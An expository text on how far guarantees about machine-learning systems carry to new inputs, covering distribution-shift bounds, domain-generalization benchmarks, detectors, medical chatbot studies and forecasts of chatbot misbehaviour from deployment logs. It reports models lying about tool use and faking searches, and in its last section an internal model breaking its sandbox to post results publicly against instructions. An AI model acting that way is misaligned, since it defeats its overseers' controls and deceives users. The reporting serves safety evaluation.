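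A single new input can make *W* infinite. In an example from *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023), a quantity takes *n* values equally often in training and *n* + 1 values equally often in use. The extra value never occurred in training, so its ratio is infinite. With *n* = 99, that value accounts for only 1% of use, so failing on it every time would raise the overall failure rate by at most one percentage point, yet the *W* bound places no limit on that rate.

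One way round this is to limit the ratio on average instead of everywhere. A standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, gives

failure rate in use ≤ √(mean squared ratio × failure rate in testing)

where the mean is over test inputs. In the example, 1% of test inputs have a ratio of 20 and the other 99% have a ratio of about 0.81, so the mean square is about 4.6. The bound comes to 5.3%, which is weaker than 1.2% but can survive a few inputs with enormous ratios. Someone now has to vouch for the 4.6, which depends mostly on the rarest inputs.

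Recent theory has made such weaker conditions more practical. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) replaces the fixed ceiling with conditions on how often the ratio becomes very large. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) also allows ratios without a ceiling and works out how many samples are enough for a given accuracy. Both improve on the method in *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation* (2020), whose error analysis has the user choose a constant smaller than one divided by the largest ratio. To choose it with confidence, the user would already have to know a good deal about *W*. *Domain-Specific Risk Minimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) uses the ratio in its theory but calls it intractable and replaces it with a constant when running the method.

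### A guarantee over a set of distributions

A developer can promise that the system will stay within its limit under every distribution in some set, instead of defending one value for one new setting. The mathematics behind such promises is called *distributionally robust optimization*. For each candidate model, it finds the distribution in the set that produces the most errors, and then it picks the model that makes the fewest errors in its worst case. For the guarantee, "out of distribution" then means anything outside the chosen set.

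The worst case depends heavily on the set. Suppose the system with routine and hard inputs always fails on the same 0.01% of routine inputs and the same 5% of hard inputs.

| Distributions that the promise covers | Worst failure rate |
|---|---|
| The tested mix only | 0.06% |
| Any mix with at most 20% hard inputs | 1.0% |
| Any distribution that makes no input more than 20 times likelier than in testing | 1.2% |
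| Any mix of routine and hard inputs | 5% |
| Any distribution over the same inputs | 100% |

In the second and fourth rows, only the balance between the two kinds of input can change. In the third row, inputs within each kind can also become more or less common, and in the worst case the entire increase is in inputs where the system fails. In the last row, every user might send only inputs where the system fails.

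Other sets are defined by a distance between inputs, so they can include films nobody tested, such as slightly darker versions of the test films. Somebody then has to decide how much darkening counts as equal to a given tilt, and how far from the test films the guarantee extends.

Training for the worst case in a very wide set can produce a cautious model that does poorly on ordinary inputs, so the developer gives up everyday performance for protection against situations that may never arise. The optimisation can show how much performance the model loses with each set, but not which unlikely situations are worth that loss to a hospital.

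### Learning from many settings

Testing in several places may reduce the guesswork. Ben-David and colleagues extended their bound to several sources and found that a mixture of sources can resemble the new setting better than any one of them. If 1% of inputs are hard at one hospital and 39% at another, an equal mixture has 20%, the same as the clinic in the example. The bound still contains a term like λ, which now depends on how well the best single model does on both the mixture and the new setting.

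Blanchard and colleagues took a more ambitious approach in 2011, treating each domain as a random draw from a distribution over domains, so that a developer with enough domains can make claims about one nobody has seen. The rule of three applies to domains just as it does to single tests. If a system stays within its limit at 30 hospitals drawn at random, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that it would exceed the limit at no more than about 10% of hospitals. To lower that bound to 1 in 1,000, the developer would need about 3,000 hospitals, which is more than most countries have.

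How the developer found the 30 hospitals also matters. Hospitals that share data with software companies have usually volunteered, and they may be larger and better equipped than the rest. The developer still has to choose a reference population, but of hospitals instead of patients, and there are far fewer hospitals to sample.

*Invariant risk minimization*, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, tries to make better use of a few domains. A program might learn to associate portable scanners with pneumonia, because staff take these scanners to the sickest patients. That association is stronger at some hospitals than at others, while an infected lung looks much the same everywhere. The method searches for features for which the same prediction rule is best in every training domain, in the hope that these features will describe the lungs rather than the scanner.

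Rosenfeld and colleagues soon showed that, in a simple linear model, the method is only sure to work if there are more training domains than misleading features. With fewer, a rule that relies on some of the misleading features can look stable in every training domain. They also showed that, in nonlinear models, a predictor can pass as invariant in training and then do no better than an ordinarily trained one in a domain that is different enough. So someone who knows the subject has to judge whether the training hospitals differ in the ways that matter, which the films alone may not show.

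*Quantile risk minimization*, from Eastwood and colleagues (2022), lets the developer choose what share of domains the guarantee should cover. If the developer picks 90%, training minimizes the error level that the model stays within in 90% of domains. This avoids both the optimism of an average and the pessimism of a worst case. But patients at the hospitals outside that 90% might well have chosen a different share.

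Theorists have since worked out more precisely how much data such claims require. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) introduces a measure of complexity, the "domain shattering dimension", to determine the number of domains needed, and *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) gives criteria for the number of samples within each domain. A developer can use these results to decide how much data to collect once someone has described the family of domains. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) shows that the standard route to a guarantee fails if the domains can be anything. Enough training domains are sufficient if the data for each answer follow bell curves that have the same shape in every domain, apart from their scale. The paper's experiments suggest that this condition is stricter than necessary, since the method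 also worked on artificial data that violated it.

The broadest result of this kind uses no distributions. In *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) ask when a learner can work out a rule for all inputs from a finite number of them. For example, a model trained to add five-digit numbers may fit its training data perfectly but fail on six-digit numbers. The researchers assume that inputs arrive in a fixed order, such as from short to long, and that the learner sees every right answer up to some point. If the list of candidate rules is finite, then any given order has a point after which the learner can identify the right rule, whichever it is.

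That point depends on the order, and no single point works for every order. Suppose two candidate rules agree on every film except those with a certain rare shadow. If all the films with that shadow come late, a million earlier films won't reveal which rule is right. Yang and colleagues prove that no matter how few candidate rules there are or how large the training set is, some division of inputs into training and test makes generalization fail for some rule. They conclude that a guarantee holds only for a particular class of rules and a particular order. A proof that a model will handle longer inputs therefore covers only length. Allowing a few errors, or going back to random sampling, doesn't by itself remove the problem.

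### Coverage on average

*Conformal prediction* offers a guarantee that needs few assumptions and works with almost any model. Instead of one answer, it gives a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. Suppose a hospital chooses 90% and has 99 past patients whose diagnoses it knows. It scores each patient by how badly the true diagnosis fitted the program's prediction, and takes the 90th smallest score as a cut-off. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis with a score no higher than the cut-off. If the new patient is exchangeable with the 99, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely, then the score of the true diagnosis is equally likely to take each rank from 1 to 100. The list therefore includes the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the program is poor, though the lists will then be long.

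Someone has to vouch for the assumption of exchangeability, which fails if next year's patients differ from last year's. A version of the guarantee corrects for covariate shift by weighting the past patients, but it uses the density ratio, which someone again has to know.

The 90% is also only an average. Among 10,000 patients, the lists might be right for all of 9,000 and wrong for all of the other 1,000, and the guarantee would still hold. Patients want to know the figure for people like themselves, but Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues proved a limit on such guarantees for numerical predictions, such as a range for a patient's blood pressure. When measurements are so fine that no two patients are exactly alike, any method that guaranteed 90% coverage for every possible patient profile, whatever the distribution, would have to produce ranges of infinite average length.

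Foygel Barber and colleagues also examined a more modest aim, 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. One crude way to achieve it is to raise overall coverage to 99%. Even if the missed 1% of patients all belonged to one such group, they would be at most a tenth of it. They proved that no method guaranteed to achieve this aim for every distribution and every group of that size can give ranges much narrower than those for 99% coverage.

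A hospital can get narrower ranges if it names a few groups in advance, such as patients over 80, and calibrates separately for each. Each named group then has its own 90% guarantee, provided there are enough past patients in it. Patients outside the named groups have only the guarantee that holds on average across all patients.

### Allowed text for a language model

All the bounds so far assume a distribution of inputs, but an attacker can send a chatbot anything. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, avoid this problem by limiting the output. Their method, VALID, combines a capable language model *L* with a much smaller guide model *G*, trained only on text about the permitted subject.

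When a user sends a prompt *x*, the large model proposes an answer *y* of *N* tokens (words or pieces of words). The system compares the probability *L*(*y*|*x*) that the large model gives this answer with the probability *G*(*y*) that the guide gives it without seeing the prompt. It releases the answer if the first is at most 2^(*kN*) times the second, where *k* is a setting the developer chooses. Otherwise it tries again, up to *T* times in all, and then declines to answer. The chance that the system produces any particular answer *y* is then at most

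2^(*kN*) × *T* × *G*(*y*)

On each attempt, the large model proposes *y* with probability *L*(*y*|*x*). The system never releases *y* if that probability is more than 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*), so the chance of releasing *y* on any one attempt is at most 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*). There are at most *T* attempts, so the total chance is at most *T* × 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*). This bound doesn't depend on the prompt, so it holds for every prompt, including attacks that nobody has yet invented.

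Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, *k* = 2, the system makes one attempt, and the large model gives each token a probability of 0.1. If the answer is on the permitted subject, the guide gives each token 0.05. The ratio is then 2 per token, which is below the limit of 4, so the system releases the answer. If the answer is on another subject, the guide gives each token 0.01. The ratio is then 10, so the system rejects it. No prompt can raise the chance of that second answer above 4²⁰ × 0.01²⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁸.

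Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. In all three cases, with settings that rejected 10% of permitted samples, 95% of off-topic samples had a bound below 1 in 10 billion. The medical system used Llama-3-8B as the large model and a guide with 184 million parameters, about a fortieth as large. With *k* low enough to keep the bound below 1 in 100,000 for every sampled off-topic answer, the system rejected 15% of permitted answers.

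They also measured how much accuracy was lost on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions. They counted a question as correct only if the large model chose the right option and the system would also have released the full answer.

| Bound on each sampled off-topic answer | Score on PubMedQA |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 66.7% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 47.7% |

Each bound covers only one forbidden text, and there are vastly many such texts. The researchers suggest that an operator who handles ten requests a second, and could tolerate one response a year from a list of forbidden ones, should aim for a chance of about one in a billion per request. At some 315 million requests a year, that is low enough for a single text. If the list had 1,000 texts, each with that bound, the bounds would allow more than 300 forbidden responses a year.

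The sum over all forbidden texts is much worse. In the 20-token example, it is about a trillion times the guide's own chance of producing forbidden text of that length. To keep the total below 1 in 1,000, the guide would have to produce forbidden text less than once in 10¹⁵ attempts, which nobody could check by sampling. Emde and colleagues accept that the total is out of reach and that no one can list every forbidden text, so they report the worst case in a finite sample.

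The method also can't determine whether an answer is true or suits the question. In the paper's example, "Once a year" is an ordinary answer for a tax chatbot, so the method would probably release it even to someone who asked how often to shower.

The developer chooses the guide's training text and so decides what counts as permitted. For the medical system, that text was about 200,000 question-and-answer pairs from PubMedQA and the large model's own responses to questions from the same source. The forbidden sample was a general reading-comprehension set, minus its medical categories. Neither collection determines what the system should do with a patient who asks in everyday language how to pay for a prescription.

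## Experiments that redraw the test distribution

Researchers can measure how much the choice of reference distribution matters by keeping a system the same, or nearly the same, and changing the test inputs. They have done this with image classifiers, a simulated robot arm and medical chatbots. Each time, changing the test changed their assessment of the system, sometimes in an unexpected direction.

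### Which data choose the model

By 2020, researchers had published more than thirty specialised methods for domain generalization. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight of them with ordinary training, which minimises errors over all the training data. The comparison used seven collections of images, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 neural networks, holding out one domain at a time for testing. With careful tuning and a larger network than most earlier studies had used, ordinary training beat the previously published results. Under equal conditions, no specialised method beat ordinary training's average by more than one percentage point.

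Every method has settings that someone must choose using data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three sources of data: spare examples from the training domains, whole training domains left out in turn, and examples from the test domain. A developer facing an unseen domain doesn't have test examples, and the researchers don't consider using them a valid way to benchmark. But the results suggest what a method could achieve with good settings.

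The choice mattered most for a set of handwritten digits whose colours help to predict the label, but differently in each domain. Invariant risk minimization, the method from the previous section, should do well here because it looks for features that relate to the label in the same way across domains.

| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimization |
|---|---|---|
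| Spare examples from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Training domains left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Examples from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

The specialised method appears useless in the first row but is almost 12 points ahead in the last. Each way of choosing settings assumes something about how the unseen domain relates to the known ones, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call such assumptions untestable.

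Later work found that some "unseen" domains resembled data the network had already been trained on. Researchers usually start from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, froze all but the last layer of such a network, so that it could learn little from the training domains. On a collection of everyday objects in four styles, the frozen network averaged 67.9% accuracy and the fully trained one 65.5%, so most of the accuracy must have come from ImageNet training. On sketches from another collection, which look much less like ImageNet, the frozen network fell to 45.9% while the fully trained one reached 77.1%. The frozen network lost its advantage when both started from training without labels, and the revised protocol changed the ranking of methods.

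How results are combined also matters. *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that ordinary training scores about as well as the best algorithm on average accuracy, but much worse on the measure the paper treats as ideal.

### What an alarm should go off for

Some developers add a detector that hands control to a safe fallback when a situation looks unfamiliar. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) tested three detectors on a simulated robot arm trained by trial and error to pick up a box and carry it to a target. Under its training conditions, the arm succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts. The researchers then kept the arm's program the same but changed its surroundings in five ways: they doubled the box's dimensions, made the box 20 times heavier, swapped it for a sphere, placed it near the edge of the table or set it moving.

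Each detector used a different definition of "unknown". The first compared the situation at a single moment, such as the positions of the box and gripper, with situations from training. The second predicted short sequences of movement, and the third predicted the next situation from the current one and the arm's action. These two raised the alarm when their predictions were wrong.

Haider and colleagues first scored the three detectors in the usual way, counting every moment in altered surroundings as OOD relative to the training distribution. The standard score, AUROC, is the chance that a detector rates a random altered moment as stranger than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. All three detectors scored almost the same.

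The researchers then looked at accidents, in which the arm dropped the box on the floor or from more than 10 centimetres above the table. They replayed each accident repeatedly, stopping the arm one step earlier each time, until they found the last moment when stopping would have prevented it. A warning now counted only if it came before that moment.

| Measure | Single moments | Sequences | Next moment |
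|---|---|---|---|
| Average AUROC | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Timely warnings, average | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| Timely warnings, heavy box | 10% | 13% | 43% |
| Timely warnings, box near the edge | 92% | 67% | 75% |
| False alarms, average | 85% | 84% | 81% |

The best detector now depended on the kind of novelty. A detector that compares single moments works well for a box near the edge, which is in an unusual place but moves normally. A heavy box, however, looks normal until the arm tries to lift it.

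The false alarms show how hard it is to tell harmless novelty from dangerous novelty. With the box near the edge, the arm succeeded 89 times in 100, yet the detector that gave the most timely warnings had a false-alarm rate of 86%. That may suit an operator who wants to know whether anything has changed, but probably not one who has to stop a production line at every alarm. The timely-warning figures also depend on the fallback, which here was to stop moving. Stopping could have prevented 51 of the 52 accidents with the big box but only 27 of the 68 with the moving box, and a better fallback might have given the detectors more time.

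Recent critics have found similar problems with image detectors. Many of these use a classifier and flag an image when the classifier's confidence is low or its internal features look unusual. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that neither sign shows whether an image comes from a different distribution. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A detector based on the network's features had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because training had never required the network to distinguish dogs from cats.

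Li and colleagues found that training a network to be unsure about unfamiliar images helped in most of their detection tests. But it cut accuracy by more than 10% on images that had changed in style or quality and still had a correct label. A developer may therefore have to choose between a system that reads a blurred image and one that rejects it. Li and colleagues say many real uses call for the first.

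A detector's rank on one benchmark is also a poor guide to its rank elsewhere. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) cites a comparison of 21 detectors on 56 differently trained versions of one network, in which no detector was best for every version. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors on 17 collections of images, treating each collection in turn as normal. They set the detectors to accept 95% of normal images and measured the share of foreign images that the detectors also accepted. Every detector accepted at least 89% of foreign images for at least one collection.

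Their explanation is that detectors measure different things. One popular score measures how closely an image matches its best category, and another measures how far that match stands out from the rest. When the normal images were birds, the first let through 2% of foreign images and the second 23%, but on ImageNet the second did better. De la Jara and colleagues combined both kinds of evidence with an existing detector, which cut the average share of foreign images let through from 42.6% to 30.5%. They also found that the traditional "foreign" images for ImageNet included a duplicate of an ImageNet photograph, so a detector could be marked wrong for correctly accepting it.

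### Having seen the style before

Earlier models trained on photographs did badly on sketches and paintings. CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, was trained on hundreds of millions of images from the web and did well on them, so it seemed to have solved much of this problem. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of CLIP's success came from sketches and paintings in its training data.

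They started with about 200 million web images and labelled 19,000 of them by hand, along with 12,000 images from standard tests. They labelled images with fine texture as natural, those with flat or simplified texture as renditions, and mixtures and doubtful cases as ambiguous. Classifiers trained on these labels then picked out 57 million images that were almost certainly natural. They trained one CLIP model on those images and another of the same design on a random 57 million from the full collection. They also removed images of the wrong style from the tests.

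| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 57 million at random | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

The first model, which had seen almost no renditions, was less than half as accurate on them as the second. All three models did about equally well on natural images, so the first wasn't simply a worse model.

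Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the images an earlier study had left in CLIP's training data were renditions. That study had removed near-duplicates of the test images and found that the model still did well, which seemed to show real skill with unseen material. Whether a test sketch of a dog counts as unseen therefore depends on whether "unseen" refers to that particular picture or to sketches in general. The line between styles is also a matter of judgment. The classifiers labeled 25% of the web images ambiguous at their ordinary settings and 64% at their strictest.

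Some of the skill carries over to new styles. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained models on controlled mixes of image styles and tested them on sketches. A model trained mostly on photographs scored 19.5%. Adding clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches, raised the score to 30.1%, compared with 44.3% for a model that had also seen sketches of the tested objects. Adding sketches of other objects from the same list lowered the score slightly, from 30.1% to 28.1%. Kempf and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to expect one of those objects whenever it saw a sketch.

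These experiments were possible because the web collection is public. Most developers of leading language models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell whether an input is OOD for the training distribution. Even the developer may struggle to tell, since settling a single question about style took so much labelling. Those who build on such a model have the same problem because, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out, using a pretrained model brings in its entire pretraining dataset.

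A test on a stated distribution is still valid when the training data are secret. If a model classifies 40% of a set of sketches correctly, that is its accuracy on those sketches, whether or not it had seen others like them. But if buyers don't know whether it had, they lose a reason to expect similar results on the next unfamiliar style. Secrecy also makes a guarantee for "inputs similar to the training data" of little use, since the developer can respond to a failure by claiming that the input was unfamiliar, and buyers can't check.

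### Patients who tell their own story

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, had doctors write ten new medical cases so that the models could not have seen them. Each case described symptoms someone might have at home. The right answer included both a relevant medical condition and one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance.

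The researchers first gave three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, the full text of each case. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. Then 1,298 members of the British public worked through the cases, some with one of these models and others with whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches. People using a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The others named relevant conditions more often and chose the right action about as often.

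Information was lost in both directions between users and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, compared with about 95% when they had the full text. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary details, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those. Many users then failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models offered 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only about a third were correct.

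The users left things out, but so do real patients, and doctors ask questions because they expect it. The models made mistakes too. Two people who described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words got different advice from a model, one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The written test accurately measured what the models could do with a complete case, but it would be a mistake to use that result to predict how they would do with the public, who rarely supply one. A developer who promised good answers to complete written cases could say it kept that promise, at least for naming conditions, but a health service that wanted a chatbot for worried patients would need a promise that covers the messages those patients send.

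The experiment has limits as a forecast. The participants acted out a script for £2.25, without the fear or symptoms of a real emergency. The models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but don't know whether users will benefit. They also tried a cheaper substitute for the participants, a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people, and their results didn't show which cases people would find hard.

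Researchers who make a test look more natural still have other choices to make. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) re-examined a report that the chatbot ChatGPT Health had underrated 51.6% of emergencies. That figure came from 16 variants of each of four written cases, where 33 of the 64 answers were not urgent enough. The original test had asked for a single letter from A to D and banned clarifying questions.

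The first study gave five newer models the same asthma emergency and varied only the answer format. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency option in 25 attempts when it had to answer with a letter, but it recommended emergency care all 25 times when answering in its own words. Two other models also did far better when answering in their own words, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

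Their second study tested six models on the original cases and found the opposite effect. In the exam format, the models underrated the basic versions of the four emergency cases 17% of the time. The figure rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely. It was 21% when the models answered the same rewritten messages with a single letter.

The testers had chosen the standard of success as well as the inputs. All the free answers that counted as underrating had recommended care the same day, which the scorers placed one step below the emergency department. Also, 60% of the free answers told the patient to seek more urgent care depending on something they should check or report. Conversations normally work this way, but an answer can't get credit for it in a test that ends after one reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also had a doctor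 review 15 disputed answers, and the doctor's judgment of the right care matched the answer key on only six.

### In another language, on a smaller model

People in places with few doctors and unreliable internet may use a small model on a local computer instead of the large one covered by a published safety test. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tested five such small models in English and in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. The models had 4 to 9 billion parameters, and two had extra medical training. The study also tested a much more capable model that runs over the internet, for comparison.

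The experiment used 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, each paired with a Hausa version. One described a child with malaria who could no longer drink, and another came from a tuberculosis patient who felt well after two months and wanted to stop treatment. Two Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian guidelines, giving 2 if an answer was correct, 1 if it was partially correct, 0 if it was wrong or unintelligible and −1 if it was harmful.

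The small models averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa, while the large model scored 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa. Sickle cell disease was the small models' best subject in English and the subject with the lowest scores in Hausa. Some failures were obvious, such as an empty response or a reply in Swahili. Others were fluent but wrong, and a patient would be more likely to act on those.

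The gap between English and Hausa is large enough that some error in the scoring wouldn't erase it. The second rater, who hadn't seen the first one's marks, gave the small models 0.18 in Hausa and the large one 2.00. It is less certain whether the small models were harmful on average. The two raters often disagreed about harm, mostly over garbled or evasive replies to emergencies. One counted these as harmful because they failed to send the patient for help, and the other did not. By the original marks, 38% of the small models' Hausa answers were harmful. The figure fell to 25% after the researchers wrote a rule to settle the disputes.

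The study is also small, with 128 answers in all, and neither rater had clinical training. National guidelines served as the answer key, but the paper's reference list still contains reminders to verify which editions were used. Oladimeji and colleagues attribute the drop to the class of model rather than the language, since the large model coped with Hausa. But they tested only one large model, and it differed from the small ones in more than size. Because they didn't run one model at several sizes, they can't separate the effects of size, compression to fit a local computer and a lack of Hausa in training.

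Even so, a clinic in northern Nigeria would be unwise to rely on one of these small models in Hausa based on its English scores. A larger study with trained raters could measure the drop more precisely, just as more participants could make the figures for the medical chatbots more precise. Such experiments can show that a verdict depends on the choice of inputs. As with the children's X-rays, they can't show which choice is right, or whether the developer should have covered Hausa or the clinic should have tested it first.

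## What records of deployed language models show

A company whose chatbot has millions of users has a record of what they sent it last month. If next month's messages are similar, the company could use that record to measure the reference distribution instead of choosing one. OpenAI has tried this on a large scale. Its method forecast common failures in ordinary chats fairly well, but the records left out many kinds of use.

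### Replaying old conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) starts from real ChatGPT conversations. The researchers pick a user's message at random, delete everything after it, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. If 30 of 100,000 replies contain invented facts, they forecast that the model will invent facts at the same rate after release.

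The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. A GPT-5 model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or false claims to have finished a task. They ran the same checks on real replies and compared the rates. For GPT-5.4, the newest of the four, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had improved the method after the model's release. They made the other comparisons in hindsight.

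OpenAI had a set of hard test prompts, taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. For nine kinds of disallowed content, the researchers compared how well the hard prompts and the simulation predicted whether the rate of that content would rise or fall from one model to the next. In 13 cases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the hard prompts in seven (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where every model had a failure rate of 0% on the prompts, so they could not predict any change. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

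In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), most forecasts were within 2 to 5 times the real rate, and the median error was 1.5 times. But overall, the simulation did no better than the much simpler method of assuming that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation gave the better forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.

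| Misbehaviour per 100,000 replies | Forecast if nothing changed | Forecast from simulation | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation's forecast of the calculator hacking rate was too low by a factor of 21, while assuming no change gave a forecast that was too low by a factor of about three. The simulation was more accurate than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer doesn't know before release which categories will change that much.

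A forecast can fail because people's conversations have changed or because the simulation differs from the live service. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations that users had already had with it. Because the conversations matched, any large gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from the simulation. The simulation accounted for most of the biggest forecast errors. If it had been perfect, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the simulation's errors came mainly from a difference between their software and the live service's, which they have since fixed.

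This is good evidence that one version's chats can stand in for the next version's, at least for common failures in the same product. Someone still has to choose which period to sample the chats from. In a typical category of failure, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, though changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of the weekly variation. The researchers sampled from long periods and now think the most recent weeks might have worked better.

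### Whose conversations count

The study left out ChatGPT Enterprise, other companies' software that calls OpenAI's models, the coding agent Codex, OpenAI's own employees, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file. It also left out users who hadn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their rates best represent the traffic left after these exclusions.

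Users made some of these choices when they opened a temporary chat or refused to share their data. OpenAI made the rest, including the decision to leave out files, which its software for the study couldn't yet handle. A lawyer who uploads contracts, or a hospital that has built OpenAI's model into its own records system, therefore has no forecast for that kind of use.

The omissions could make the forecast much too low. Suppose the slice makes up 70% of all use and the model fails there once in 10,000 replies. If it fails ten times as often in the other 30%, the overall rate is 3.7 in 10,000, almost four times what a correct forecast for the slice would give.

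The researchers extended the method to coding agents, using about 120,000 work sessions from OpenAI's own staff. Agents edit files and contact other systems, so replaying a session with live tools could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. To avoid this, another model simulated the tools' responses. A GPT-5.4 judge compared a real and a simulated ending for each session, and at first picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to the network. The judge's error rate rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing. Programmers at other companies may give their agents quite different work.

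### A reference distribution that outsiders can choose

Regulators and academics usually can't sample a company's private logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested WildChat as a public substitute. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with older OpenAI models, which people used for free in return for agreeing to publication. The OpenAI researchers replaced the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations with one from a newer model, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real ChatGPT traffic.

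For three recent models, forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, against 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, even though the conversations were two or three years old. But in a wider comparison that added two earlier models, the errors were about 37 times as large for six categories related to agents' work, such as false claims about tools or finished tasks. WildChat consists mostly of short chats and has little work of that kind.

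Researchers can also use public data to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies as misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in a ranking from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings put 53 of 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll don't know why the rankings agree. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency that also affects rare, serious failures, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary failures, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about serious ones.

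An outsider who uses WildChat is still choosing a reference distribution, and a rather odd one. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting. But anyone can inspect the data and argue for a different set, which they can't do with private logs. OpenAI checked WildChat only against its own traffic, so it may be a worse guide to how other companies' models behave in use.

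### Uses that no record contains

Past conversations can't show how people will use abilities that earlier models lacked. If last year's model couldn't carry out a week-long research project, few people will have asked it to, and those who tried probably gave up early. Replaying those conversations tests the new model on requests that suited the old one. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence about sudden changes in what models can do.

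OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use, staff saw failures that the company's tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the public rules of the exercise called for posting them on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its *sandbox*, the software barrier around it, and then posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up at the barrier, so testing them could not have revealed this behaviour.

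A small failure rate per step can become a large one over a long task. If a model takes an unacceptable action at one step in 1,000, independently of the other steps, then about 2% of 20-step tasks and 86% of 2,000-step tasks will include at least one such action. OpenAI also found that every step in a session could look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the outcome, which makes the problem harder than this calculation suggests.

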